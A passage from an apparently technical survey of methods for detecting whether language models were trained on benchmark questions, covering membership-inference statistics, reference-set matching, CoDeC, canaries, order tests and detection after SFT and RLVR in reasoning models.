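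If the benchmark leaked and the reference set contains a near-copy of one of its questions, that reference question is partly a member, which shrinks the gap between the two sets. Removing such copies from the reference set alone can create a new mismatch. Duan and colleagues removed non-members from the Pile that shared too many word sequences with the training data, and Meeus and colleagues ran their word-count classifier on the filtered data. For the Pile's maths problems, the classifier's AUROC was 0.50 on the original random split and 0.80 after the strictest filtering, which had left mostly unusual texts among the non-members. An auditor should remove duplicates from the whole pool before dividing it, or at least apply the same rule to both sides.

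### Overlapping collections in simulations

Computing an AUROC for whole collections requires many collections, and unseen texts are often scarce. Puerto and colleagues had about 4,800 unseen arXiv papers, enough for only nine separate collections of 500, so they drew 1,000 collections that could overlap. Two random collections of 500 from this pool share about 52 papers on average.

The overlap makes the result look more certain than it is. Every collection reflects the peculiarities of its pool, and drawing more collections doesn't average these out. Suppose the model's scores carry no membership signal, and the members and non-members each come from a pool of 4,800. The two pools' averages will still differ a little by chance. If they differ by one standard error, collections of 500 will give an AUROC of about 0.63, or 0.37 if the difference is in the other direction. With 1,000 collections,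 either figure would look very precise.

This probably contributes to the large differences between seeds in the Pythia results. It matters little for Phi-2, because two sets of 20 questions drawn from a pool of several thousand rarely share a question. A careful report would give the pool size and the number of collections, and would draw new pools to estimate the uncertainty.

### Checking the match with a blind baseline

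A blind baseline can reveal a mismatch before the auditor runs the model. Meeus and colleagues counted the words that appeared in at least 5 percent of the texts. They then trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. As in dataset inference, testing on held-out data guards against patterns that arose by chance.

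Das and colleagues added a check for differences that affect only a few texts, because two sets can be similar on average and still contain some texts that are easy to identify as coming from one set. They looked for words and short phrases that were common in one set and rare in the other, then used held-out data to test the ones that best distinguished the sets. For maths questions, it would also make sense to check length, the number of digits and the type of answer.

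If the baseline does clearly better than chance, the auditor should find another reference set. A result near 0.5 is only weak evidence that the sets match. The word-count classifier ignores word order and meaning, so Meeus and colleagues treat its AUROC as a lower bound on how different the sets are. Small samples also make the AUROC imprecise. With 100 held-out texts on each side, the standard error near 0.5 is about 0.04, too large to detect a mismatch that would give 0.53. Detecting that mismatch reliably takes about 1,300 texts on each side, roughly the size of the GSM8K test set, and at that size the mismatch alone would typically produce a p-value of 0.005.

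A more direct check is to run the same test on a model that can't have trained on the benchmark, such as an older model or the base model before fine-tuning. If that model also shows a gap, differences between the question sets probably caused it. Splitting the reference set in two and comparing the halves can reveal errors in the code, but it doesn't test whether the reference set matches the benchmark.

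### The 2026 audit of 25 models

The most extensive evidence on what happens with imperfect reference sets comes from the audit by Zarzecki and colleagues. They tested dataset inference, a version of it with synthetic reference texts (post-hoc dataset inference), and CoDeC, which needs no reference set. Adding up their published results by method gives this breakdown, with inconclusive verdicts counted as wrong:

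| Method | Correct verdicts | Correct if every verdict had been "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 | 96 of 144 |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 of 47 | 28 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 96 of 144 |
| Total | 201 of 335 | 220 of 335 |

Most of the evaluations involved data the model had not trained on, so a rule that always answered "clean" would have been right more often than the three methods together. Only dataset inference did better than this rule, flagging 23 of the 48 sets that a model had trained on and wrongly flagging 14 of the other 96.

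The performance of dataset inference depended heavily on the reference set. On the Pile, where the reference texts came from a random split, it was correct in 28 of 32 cases, with no false positives. The researchers then tested it on OLMo 2, whose post-training data includes the training split of GSM8K but not those of MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, or DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. It correctly flagged GSM8K's training split in all three model sizes, but it also wrongly flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP in all three.

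Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the official splits differ in difficulty, style or construction. If so, the correct verdicts on GSM8K are weak evidence too, because a similar difference could have produced them even if the model had not been trained on the questions. The researchers did not run a clean model on the same splits, which would have helped to show whether this happened.

The Polish PLLuM models show how useful such a control can be. Dataset inference flagged the alignment data, which the developers used in a later training stage, in all six fine-tuned models, although only three had trained on it. The test also flagged it in all five base models, none of which had trained on it. An auditor who tested only a fine-tuned model would have had no warning that the test could give false positives on this data.

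The audit also covered models with undisclosed training data. Dataset inference flagged the GSM8K training split in Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 models but not in Google's Gemma 3, and the researchers infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on it. Comparing models is more informative than any single result, since all of them were tested on the same two sets of questions. The comparison still isn't conclusive, because a difference in style or difficulty between the sets can affect some models more than others.

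### Synthetic reference texts

Post-hoc dataset inference uses synthetic text in place of the missing reference set. The auditor cuts the suspect texts into snippets and trains a separate language model, the generator, on some of them. The auditor then gives the generator the beginnings of the other snippets, and it writes new endings. The real endings serve as the suspect set and the synthetic ones as the reference set.

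Synthetic text is never quite like real text, so the method includes its own blind baseline, a classifier that tries to separate real endings from synthetic ones using only the text. A second classifier also receives membership scores from the suspect model. If the second classifier does significantly better than the first, the model apparently responds to the real endings in a way that their wording does not explain.

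This works only if the generator is good. When Zarzecki and colleagues trained it on 2,000 documents per source, the text-only classifier already reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90, and the membership scores added almost nothing. On Common Crawl, for example, they raised the AUROC from 0.880 to 0.899 for the smallest model. At this scale, the method detected only one of the 19 sets that a model had trained on. It also wrongly flagged unseen Hacker News posts as training data for all four Pythia models, with p-values between 0.006 and 0.049.

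When the generator was trained on nearly all of each source, the text-only AUROCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the method became noticeably more accurate. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on European Parliament proceedings, the membership scores now raised the AUROC from 0.509 to 0.575, and the p-value fell from about 1 to below 0.001. A benchmark of a few hundred questions doesn't contain that much text to train a generator on.

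### CoDeC

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use the suspect model as its own reference. Their method, CoDeC, measures the average log-probability of each question's tokens, then measures it again with another question from the same benchmark placed in front. The added question usually helps a model predict an unfamiliar question. If the model has already learned the benchmark's style and content, the added question helps little and may disturb what the model has memorized.

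The CoDeC score is the percentage of questions that become less probable when the extra question comes first. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80 percent as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60 percent as no evidence. The method needs only about 100 questions for a stable score.

Their main result is an AUROC of 99.9 percent for separating datasets that models had trained on from datasets they had not. The first group consisted of general training text such as Wikipedia articles and code, while the second included many benchmarks and other material published later, so the groups differ in much more than membership. A fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that CoDeC responds to training. After the researchers fine-tuned four models on various datasets, the scores for those datasets always rose above 90 percent.

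But CoDeC can't distinguish the questions a model was trained on from others in the same distribution. A model fine-tuned on part of MMLU also got high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it hadn't been trained on. Zarzecki and colleagues found the same problem on the Pile, where CoDeC flagged every combination of model and split, 16 with training splits and 16 with held-out splits. A model legitimately trained on GSM8K's training questions could therefore get a high CoDeC score on the test questions without having been trained on any of them.

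Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high CoDeC score does not prove membership, and recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark. They also found two cases in which the score is misleading. A dataset of nearly identical items scores low even if the model was trained on it, because each item helps to predict the next. And OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99 percent on every dataset, because it kept predicting the end of the text and the start of its own reasoning. CoDeC may therefore mislead on other reasoning models too.

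### Kernel divergence

*How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?* (Choi, Khanov and colleagues, 2025) proposes fine-tuning the suspect model on the benchmark and measuring how much its internal representations change. The method assumes that further training changes the representations of questions the model has already been trained on less than those of new questions.

The auditor records an embedding, a vector that represents the text inside the model, for each question before and after fine-tuning. For every pair of questions, let d be the squared distance between their embeddings before fine-tuning and d′ the squared distance afterwards. In its simplest form, the kernel divergence score is

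score = −(1/E) × sum over all pairs of exp(−d) × |d′ − d|

where E is a normalizing factor. The exponential gives more weight to questions that were close together at the start. If a pair moves from 0.4 to 0.9, it contributes 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.34 to the sum, while a pair that moves only from 0.4 to 0.5 contributes 0.07. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means more contamination.

Choi and colleagues mixed seen and unseen texts in different proportions and checked whether the score rose with the proportion of seen texts. On random splits of six Pile sources, with 500 texts from each, the average rank correlation was 0.944, where 1 means the score ranked all the mixtures in the right order. Random splits avoid the differences in date between seen and unseen texts that affect WikiMIA.

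The result shows that the score can rank mixtures from a single source. But the score comes with no p-value or expected value for a clean benchmark, and two benchmarks may score differently for reasons unrelated to contamination. The details of the fine-tuning also matter. On WikiMIA, fine-tuning for four passes instead of one reduced the linear correlation between the score and the contamination rate from 0.993 to 0.643. Zarzecki and colleagues did not include kernel divergence in their audit, so there is no comparable evidence of how it performs on real benchmarks.

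### Can a membership test prove training?

Puerto and colleagues concluded from the Phi-2 experiment that membership inference could provide "strong evidence in legal cases" about fine-tuning data. They were explicitly disagreeing with Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such tests can't support an accusation against the developer of a large commercial model. The argument has four steps:

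1. An accuser has to show that the test would rarely accuse an innocent developer, which means putting a limit on its false-positive rate.
2. The relevant false-positive rate concerns models that the same developer could have trained on the same data without the disputed text. The question is how many of these models the test would flag.
3. Nobody outside the company can produce such models, because the training data and methods are secret and retraining is too expensive.
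4. The usual substitutes do not measure this rate. They test the one existing model on other texts, and those texts may differ from the disputed one.

An example illustrates the fourth step. Suppose a model that never trained on a certain text is equally likely to have a loss of 0 or 1 on it, depending on chance events in training, and has a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag half of all such models on that text, but someone who measured its false positive rate on the other texts would get zero.

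Maini and colleagues try to avoid the problem by comparing a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that publishing a text also changes the rest of the training data. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because its training data includes reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about him.

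The Phi-2 result does not refute this argument, because it comes from a single model whose training questions Puerto's team knew. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept that this type of experiment can show a low false-positive rate for the particular model and data, but it does not establish the rate for a different model whose training data is secret.

Some of the premises are weaker for a fine-tuned model, though. Retraining a small model is affordable, so an auditor could fine-tune the public base model several times on similar questions, leaving out the benchmark, and count how often the test flags the resulting models. This would estimate the false-positive rate in step 2, although the auditor would have to guess the developer's data and settings.

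The objection about publication also depends on what the auditor wants to show. Forum users may copy a benchmark's questions and discuss the solutions, and a developer may train on those pages without downloading the benchmark. The accusation that the developer used the benchmark file would then be false, but the questions would still have been in the training data and the score would still be suspect.

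### Withholding part of the benchmark

Zhang, Das and colleagues also show how to make a valid test. Suppose someone chooses the text x at random from a set X before publishing it, and the choice has no influence on the model unless the model trains on x. The auditor ranks all the texts in X by how member-like the model finds them, and accuses the developer if x is among the top k. If the model did not train on x, then

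false-positive rate ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of texts in the set. The bound holds for any model, however strange, because the randomness comes from the choice of x. Nobody needs to retrain anything.

The creators of a new benchmark can write more questions than they need, remove duplicates and choose at random which ones to publish. They keep the rest private as the reference set. If the model never trained on the published questions, every way of dividing the questions was equally likely, so a permutation test gives a valid p-value. Difficulty and style differ between the sets only by chance, which the p-value accounts for.

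However, the private questions can't be used for ordinary evaluation. If the creators write 1,000 questions and withhold half, the effective sample size is 250. Withholding only 200 reduces it to 160 but leaves 800 questions for evaluation, which may be a better compromise. The auditor should run the private questions on a downloaded copy of the model, because sending them to a company's servers would expose them. The method can't be applied to benchmarks that are already fully public, such as GSM8K.

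A developer could offer a similar test by randomly holding out part of its fine-tuning data and giving both parts to an auditor. The auditor could then measure how well a membership score works on that model, but would have to trust the developer's account of which part it trained on.

### Canaries

A canary is a random string, such as a nine-digit number, that a benchmark's creators hide in the published files. The auditor compares the model's loss on the canary with its loss on other random numbers of the same length. If the canary has the 37th-lowest loss among 10,000 numbers, the p-value is 0.0037. People are unlikely to discuss a meaningless number elsewhere, as they do Harry Potter, so the model is unlikely to have learned it from other text.

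Canaries are better suited to detecting whether a benchmark file was in the pre-training data than to detecting SFT on its questions. A developer who extracts the questions from the file and has a larger model write solutions will probably leave the canary behind. Even if the canary stays in the question, loss masking removes it from the training targets. A null result is therefore only weak evidence that the model wasn't fine-tuned on the questions.

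Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. One is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that a model may pick up in training. The other is verbatim extraction, in which a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long, unpredictable passage. They mention 50 tokens as a typical minimum length for the passage, which is longer than many benchmark questions.

### Tests of question order

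Yonatan Oren and colleagues devised a test that needs only the benchmark's own questions. Zawalski and colleagues describe it as comparing the model's loss on the benchmark in its published order with its loss on the same questions in random orders. A model that memorized the file should have a lower loss on the published order. If the loss on that order is lower than on each of 99 random orders, the p-value is 1/100.

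Difficulty and style can't distort the comparison, because every ordering contains the same questions. But the published order has to be arbitrary. If a benchmark groups its questions by topic or arranges them from easy to hard, even a model that never saw it may assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

The test works only if the model was trained on the questions in their published order. In pre-training, this can happen when a whole benchmark file becomes one long document. In SFT, each question with its solution is normally a separate training example, and the training program shuffles the examples, often again before each pass. Even if the program packs several examples into one sequence, each example's neighbours are random. The model could therefore memorize every question without assigning a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one.

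In their comparison on WikiMIA, Choi and colleagues found that the order test's rank correlation with the contamination rate was only 0.08. WikiMIA is a later selection of separate Wikipedia articles, so the model had no published order to learn. The low correlation is therefore not evidence against the test on benchmark files, but it illustrates what an auditor should expect after shuffled fine-tuning, when the model has seen the texts but not in their published order.

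## Reasoning models trained in several stages

Phi-2 went through a single round of SFT, on chains of thought that averaged 124 tokens. Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and their developers train them in several stages. Pre-training comes first, often followed by mid-training on selected high-quality data, then SFT on worked solutions, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model generates many responses to each question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes responses like the correct ones more probable.

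Benchmark questions can leak into any of these stages. Not all such models can be tested as well as Phi-2, where the single-question AUROC was 0.793, and on some of them the usual scores detect almost no leakage.

### Detection after SFT on long chains of thought

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports the most direct measurements. The researchers used six benchmarks: OlympiadBench (674 competition problems), Minerva Math (272 quantitative problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), AMC 2023 (40 secondary-school maths problems) and AIME 2024 and 2025 (30 each). They put a random half of each benchmark into the SFT data and kept the other half as non-members. The fine-tuned model answered every question eight times, and each detector averaged its scores over the eight responses. The detectors had no access to the chains of thought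 used in training, which an outsider would also lack.

The first model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction model. Its SFT data contained 10,000 general reasoning examples as well as the leaked questions, each of which it saw fifteen times. The other four models could already reason well before they trained on the leaked halves. The last column averages those four:

| Score | AUROC, ordinary instruction model | AUROC, models that already reasoned well |
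|---|---|---|
| Reference ratio | 0.891 | 0.604 |
| Mean loss | 0.755 | 0.583 |
| Min-K% | 0.750 | 0.581 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.534 | 0.499 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.496 | 0.563 |

The paper gives 0.587 for the reference ratio on the strong reasoners, averaged over three of the four models. By either figure, the best detector was only slightly better than guessing. Average benchmark accuracy still rose, from 48 to 60 percent on one model and from 54 to 57 percent on the model that gained least.

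The researchers attribute the failure to generalization. SFT raised the probabilities that the strong reasoners gave to their responses by a similar amount on the leaked questions and the unseen halves. A model that can already reason at length seems to learn something about solving this type of problem, which helps with every problem of the type. Long chains also vary between samples, so the model does not reproduce one memorized text for each leaked question.

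Suppose that SFT raises the average log-probability per token from −0.50 to −0.35 on leaked questions and from −0.50 to −0.36 on unseen ones. An auditor who compared the model before and after fine-tuning would see a gain of 0.15 on the benchmark, but 0.14 of it would appear even if the developer had trained only on similar questions. Only the remaining 0.01 is evidence of membership. A reference set with a different type of question would not show this general gain, so the test would give a positive result for any model trained on questions similar to the benchmark.

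Later reinforcement learning generally weakens the signal that SFT leaves.

### Why the AIME results decide little

All of these AUROCs describe single questions, and some of them rest on very few. Each AIME benchmark supplied 15 members and 15 non-members. If a score carries no information, the standard error of its AUROC is

√((15 + 15 + 1) / (12 × 15 × 15)) ≈ 0.11

An AUROC between about 0.29 and 0.71 is therefore consistent with guessing. On the ordinary instruction model, the reference ratio reached an AUROC of 1.00 on AIME 2025 and 0.82 on AIME 2024. Both are clearly better than guessing, but the difference between them could be noise.

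The zlib ratio is a more worrying example. On the four strong reasoners, its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.74 on AIME 2025, but between 0.37 and 0.44 on AIME 2024. If the researchers used the same random halves for every model, which seems likely, the four models' scores may be similar only because the 2025 members happened to need shorter or longer solutions than the non-members. Testing more models on the same halves would not average out that difference.

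The six-benchmark averages have the same problem because they weight every benchmark equally. By the same formula, the standard error of such an average is about 0.03, and the 60 AIME problems account for two-thirds of its variance. OlympiadBench has more than eleven times as many questions as the two AIME years together, but it gets only a sixth of the weight and adds almost nothing to the variance.

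### What pooling could recover

Even an AUROC of 0.604 could be enough to detect training on a whole benchmark. By the planning formula, it corresponds to an efficacy of 0.37, so detecting a fully leaked benchmark would require an effective sample size of about 45.

OlympiadBench is large enough to check this, because the AUROC is the rank test's statistic in another form. With 337 questions on each side, the standard error under the null hypothesis is only 0.022. Dividing the distance from 0.5 by this figure turns the published AUROCs for the reference ratio into approximate dataset-level results:

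| Model | AUROC on OlympiadBench | Standard errors above 0.5 | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.579 | 3.6 | 0.0002 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.465 | −1.6 | 0.94 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.624 | 5.5 | below 10⁻⁷ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.599 | 4.5 | below 10⁻⁵ |

Results that were "near random" for single questions would therefore have given a clear detection for the whole set on three of the four models. These are calculations from the published AUROCs, since the researchers ran no pooled test. They also assume that the tester has a random half of the same benchmark that the model never trained on to use as a reference set, which an outsider would not have. The second model for the ratio was another 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

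Pooling questions helps only when the scores of members and non-members differ on average. The AUROC for the Qwen-7B model was below 0.5, so adding questions of the same kind would not have produced a detection.

An experiment on RLVR shows such a case under better control. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, took questions from MATH-500 that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model could solve sometimes but not always. They put 64 into a set of 640 RLVR prompts and held back another 64. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same model on the members' reference solutions. They then measured the loss on the reference solutions:

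| Training | AUROC of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| SFT, one pass | 0.661 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.908 |
| RLVR, matched to one pass | 0.493 |
| RLVR, matched to two passes | 0.494 |

RLVR raised the model's accuracy on the training prompts from 55 to 72 percent, and by the end the loss on the members' reference solutions had increased by 0.56 nats (the unit of a natural logarithm). But the loss on the unseen questions increased by the same amount, and the difference between the groups stayed below 0.01 nats. The reward depended only on the final answer, so nothing in the training made the model more likely to reproduce the wording of those solutions.

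The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in AUROC after the longer RLVR run is −0.009 to 0.016. Even if the true change were 0.016, detecting a complete leak would take an effective sample size of about 1,900 according to the planning formula, and a slight mismatch in the reference set would obscure the signal.

The model's answers did differ between the two groups. Over 32 attempts per question, accuracy on the members rose from 14.1 to 17.0 percent, while accuracy on the non-members fell from 13.2 to 8.8 percent. The final gap of 8.2 percentage points is only modest evidence, because its confidence interval is wide (0.8 to 15.9). It suggests that an auditor should look at how a model answers a question, as well as at the probabilities it gives to a supplied text.

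### Matched comparisons across the training stages

In the experiments so far, researchers introduced the leaks deliberately. OLMo-Detect, from October 2026, instead tested the OLMo 2 models' actual training data, at every stage from pre-training to RLVR. Shi, Xiang and colleagues matched members to non-members in vocabulary and length, and rejected any candidate non-member if 20 percent or more of its 13-token sequences occurred anywhere in the training data.

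The zlib ratio, one of the oldest and simplest scores, had the best average AUROC, 0.68. A supervised method trained on known members and non-members did no better, and its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers trained it on different kinds of text from the kind they tested it on. An auditor who learns the weights for a combined score on one dataset may therefore find that they work less well on another.

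The results for the stages after mid-training varied widely. In the table, the "better tests" are those whose average AUROC over all the data was at least 0.60. The last column applies the planning formula to their results, for a leak of one-fifth of a benchmark and a very large reference set:

| Stage | Texts | AUROC, all tests | AUROC, better tests | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Aya (multilingual instructions) | 0.57 | 0.59 | about 1,500 |
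| SFT | WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 0.60 | 0.62 | about 830 |
| Preference training | WildChat prompts with ranked responses | 0.50 | 0.50 | no number is enough |
| RLVR | MATH with chains of thought | 0.63 | 0.74 | about 190 |
| RLVR | GSM8K with chains of thought | 0.70 | 0.90 | about 50 |

The stages used different kinds of data, and purpose-made maths problems are unusually easy to detect, so these results don't establish that RLVR leaves a stronger trace than SFT. Dai and colleagues found the opposite. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues left out the three sets of purpose-made problems, the gap in the better tests' average AUROC between the easiest and hardest stages fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

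GSM8K also appeared in OLMo 2's mid-training data, where the loss is computed directly on the text. The model may therefore have learned the questions during mid-training, and RLVR may explain little of the high AUROC for the RLVR data. When a model is trained in several stages, a positive result does not show at which stage the questions leaked. To find the stage, an auditor needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved between stages.

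The unsupervised tests worked better on larger models, but improved little beyond 13 billion parameters. Their average AUROC rose from 0.56 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion. The findings also held on OLMo 3, a newer model family, where five of the best tests had AUROCs between 0.95 and 1.00 on GSM8K.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues then repeated some comparisons without matching the members to the non-members. On mathematical web pages, this raised the AUROC of perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib ratio by 0.31. The same mismatch can produce a false alarm with one score and hide a leak with another, so an auditor can't assume they know which way a poor reference set will bias the result.

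### Self-Critique

Since RLVR does not train a model to reproduce a given text, several groups have looked for traces of training in the model's behaviour. Self-Critique and Min-kNN Distance both produce a score for each question and were evaluated on single questions. The Zero-CoT Probe produces one result for a whole benchmark.

*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that RLVR narrows the range of solutions a model produces. Its method, Self-Critique, tests whether the model can depart from its usual solution when asked to. The method uses entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are plausible.

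1. The model answers the question by greedy decoding, and the auditor records the entropy at each token.
2. The auditor shows the model this answer and asks for a different solution, again recording the entropy at each token.
3. The auditor compares the two sequences of entropies. If they are very similar, the question counts as a likely member.

The score is the cosine similarity of the two sequences multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall in the same places. Suppose the first answer has entropies of 0.8, 0.1, 0.6 and 0, and the second has 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5. Padding the second list with a zero gives a cosine similarity of 0.99. The lengths are 4 and 3, so the score is 0.99 × 3/4 = 0.74.

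The auditor needs probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Using the top three instead of the top 50 lowered the AUROC on AIME 2025 from 0.716 to 0.702.

To test the method, Tao and colleagues added half of AIME 2024 and half of AIME 2025 to a large set of RLVR maths problems. They also trained on two kinds of synthetic logic puzzle, which no model could have seen in pre-training, and generated more puzzles to serve as non-members. The average AUROC was 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, while likelihood-based scores stayed close to 0.5. On the Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.72 for each AIME year, but each figure again comes from 15 members and 15 non-members and is only about two standard errors above chance.

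Later comparisons have mostly failed to reproduce these results. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, followed the same procedure for the logic puzzles and obtained much lower AUROCs for Self-Critique:

| Model and puzzle type | Tao and colleagues | Zhang, Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Knights and Knaves | 0.66 | 0.53 |
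| Qwen, satisfiability | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-Math, Knights and Knaves | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-Math, satisfiability | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Zhang, Yue and colleagues found an average of 0.51 for Self-Critique across eight models, though they had a competing method to promote. OLMo-Detect, whose team had no competing method, reported 0.47 on the preference and RLVR data. Self-Critique reached 0.75 on the maths prompts of one model that had gone through prolonged reinforcement learning, so it may need a longer RLVR stage than most of these models had.

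An auditor could enter the Self-Critique scores of a whole benchmark into a rank test, but cannot plan such an audit because of the disagreement over AUROC. For a complete leak, the planning formula gives a required effective sample size of 16 if the true AUROC is 0.67, but about 4,900 if it is 0.51.

### Min-kNN Distance

Zhang, Yue and colleagues based their method on the same narrowing of solutions, but measured it by comparing many responses to one question. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with RLVR and watched how its responses changed. Recurring fragments of algebra and symbolic reasoning increased much faster than restatements of the problem or stock phrases. By the end, the responses to most training prompts fell into two to four groups, each taking a different approach to the problem.

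Responses to unseen prompts showed much of the same change. After 50 steps of training, the researchers counted 856 recurring fragments of symbolic reasoning for the training prompts and 840 for unseen ones. After 200 steps, the counts were 4,673 and 3,476. So RLVR, like SFT on strong reasoners, has a mostly general effect, plus a smaller one specific to the training prompts. With RLVR, though, the specific effect was large enough to measure.

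Min-kNN Distance works as follows:

1. Sample 32 responses to the question.
2. For each pair, count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other, and divide by the length of the longer response.
3. For each response, find the distance to its nearest neighbour among the other 31.
4. Average the ten smallest of these distances. A low average marks the question as a likely member.

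The nearest neighbours matter because a model may alternate between several fixed solutions. Suppose four responses form two pairs, with a distance of 0.2 within the first pair, 0.3 within the second and 0.7 between responses from different pairs. The average over all six distances is 0.55, which makes the responses look diverse. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the average of the two smallest is 0.2, which is low because the responses within each pair are similar.

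The method needs no token probabilities, so it can work on models that return only text. It requires 32 full responses per question, or 16,000 for MATH500. A higher sampling temperature makes the test more sensitive. It encourages varied responses, so a model that still repeats itself has narrowed its solutions more.

Across eight models trained with RLVR, the AUROC averaged 0.70, compared with 0.60 for perplexity. On the four public models among them, it averaged 0.72. The tests on these four compared 300 members from each model's published training data with 300 non-members from AIME, BeyondAIME, Omni-Math and MATH-500. The two groups therefore differ in source and probably in difficulty. Harder problems tend to produce longer and more varied attempts, which would look like non-membership even if the model had trained on neither group.

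The other four models were trained on the logic puzzles, where members and non-members were of the same kind. Min-kNN Distance averaged 0.68 on these models, ranging from 0.57 to 0.80. This is the better evidence that the method responds to membership. It also suggests that the difference in source did not inflate the overall average by much, although maths problems and logic puzzles are hard to compare.

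Two further results are harder to interpret for the same reason. When the researchers paraphrased the members for one of the public models, the AUROC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. They conclude that the method detects a way of reasoning rather than specific wording, but a difference in difficulty between members and non-members would also persist after paraphrasing. On OpenR1-Distill-7B, a model fine-tuned on the outputs of a stronger reasoner, Min-kNN Distance reached 0.76, ahead of perplexity at 0.70. This setting is closest to the SFT audits, but the result would be much more useful with a matched set of non-members.

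At an AUROC of 0.68, the planning formula gives an effective sample size of about 14 if all the questions leaked and 350 if one-fifth did. As with Self-Critique, the auditor would have to add the pooling and find a matched reference set, neither of which Zhang, Yue and colleagues tested.

### The Zero-CoT Probe

The Zero-CoT Probe handles both the trace and the reference set differently. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning hides memorization. A capable model gets a question right whether it remembers the answer or works it out, so its ordinary accuracy doesn't show which it did. If it has to answer immediately, it can still recall a remembered answer but usually can't complete a calculation that needs several steps.

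With a downloadable model, the auditor begins the response with the words that introduce a final answer, so the model has to fill in the answer. With a commercial model, the auditor can only instruct it to give just the answer. The auditor then records one of four measurements for each question: whether the answer is correct, whether it matches the model's answer after normal reasoning, the probability of the correct answer's first token, or the average probability of all the correct answer's tokens.

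Some models can do a fair amount of arithmetic without writing it down. To allow for this, Lan and colleagues pair each benchmark question with a rewritten twin with the same logical structure but different wording and numbers. In one example, a stack of six books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and the question is how many pages each book has on average (160). The twin has five notebooks in a stack of 15 inches, with 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. A model that calculates should do equally well on both questions, but remembering the answer to the first would not help it answer the second.

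The twins serve as the reference set, so the probe doesn't need a separate collection of unseen questions, as some other tests do. Each twin matches its original in topic, structure and approximate length. For right-or-wrong measurements, the probe uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs in which the model gets both questions right or both wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the model gets only the original right in 12 and only the twin right in three. If it had no advantage on the originals, each of these 15 pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of at least 12 favouring the originals would then be 576/32,768, so the p-value is about 0.018.

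Lan and colleagues convert the p-value into a number they call Contamination Confidence. For p below about 0.37, the conversion is

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), and confidence = B / (B + 1)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not the efficacy. A p-value of 0.018 gives a B of 5.2 and a confidence of 0.84. The usual cut-off of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71, and any p-value above 0.37 gives 0.5, the lowest possible.

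B is an upper bound on how strongly the data can favour contamination, and the formula assumes that contamination was as likely as not before the test. A confidence of 0.84 therefore means that, under that assumption, the probability that the benchmark leaked is at most 0.84. Lan and colleagues present this number as a measure of severity, but it doesn't measure how much of the benchmark leaked, because with enough questions even a small leak pushes it towards 1.

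The first experiments used two maths models whose developers had confirmed that they trained on the training splits of GSM8K and MATH. As a clean comparison, Lan and colleagues used GSM1K, a set of similar problems published after both models' training data ended. These are some of the accuracies without reasoning:

| Model | Questions | Originals correct | Twins correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
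| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K, trained on | 29.7% | 21.7% | 0.993 |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH, trained on | 37.3% | 20.4% | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH, trained on | 49.3% | 31.3% | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1K, unseen | 16.0% | 18.3% | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1K, unseen | 23.3% | 22.2% | 0.500 |

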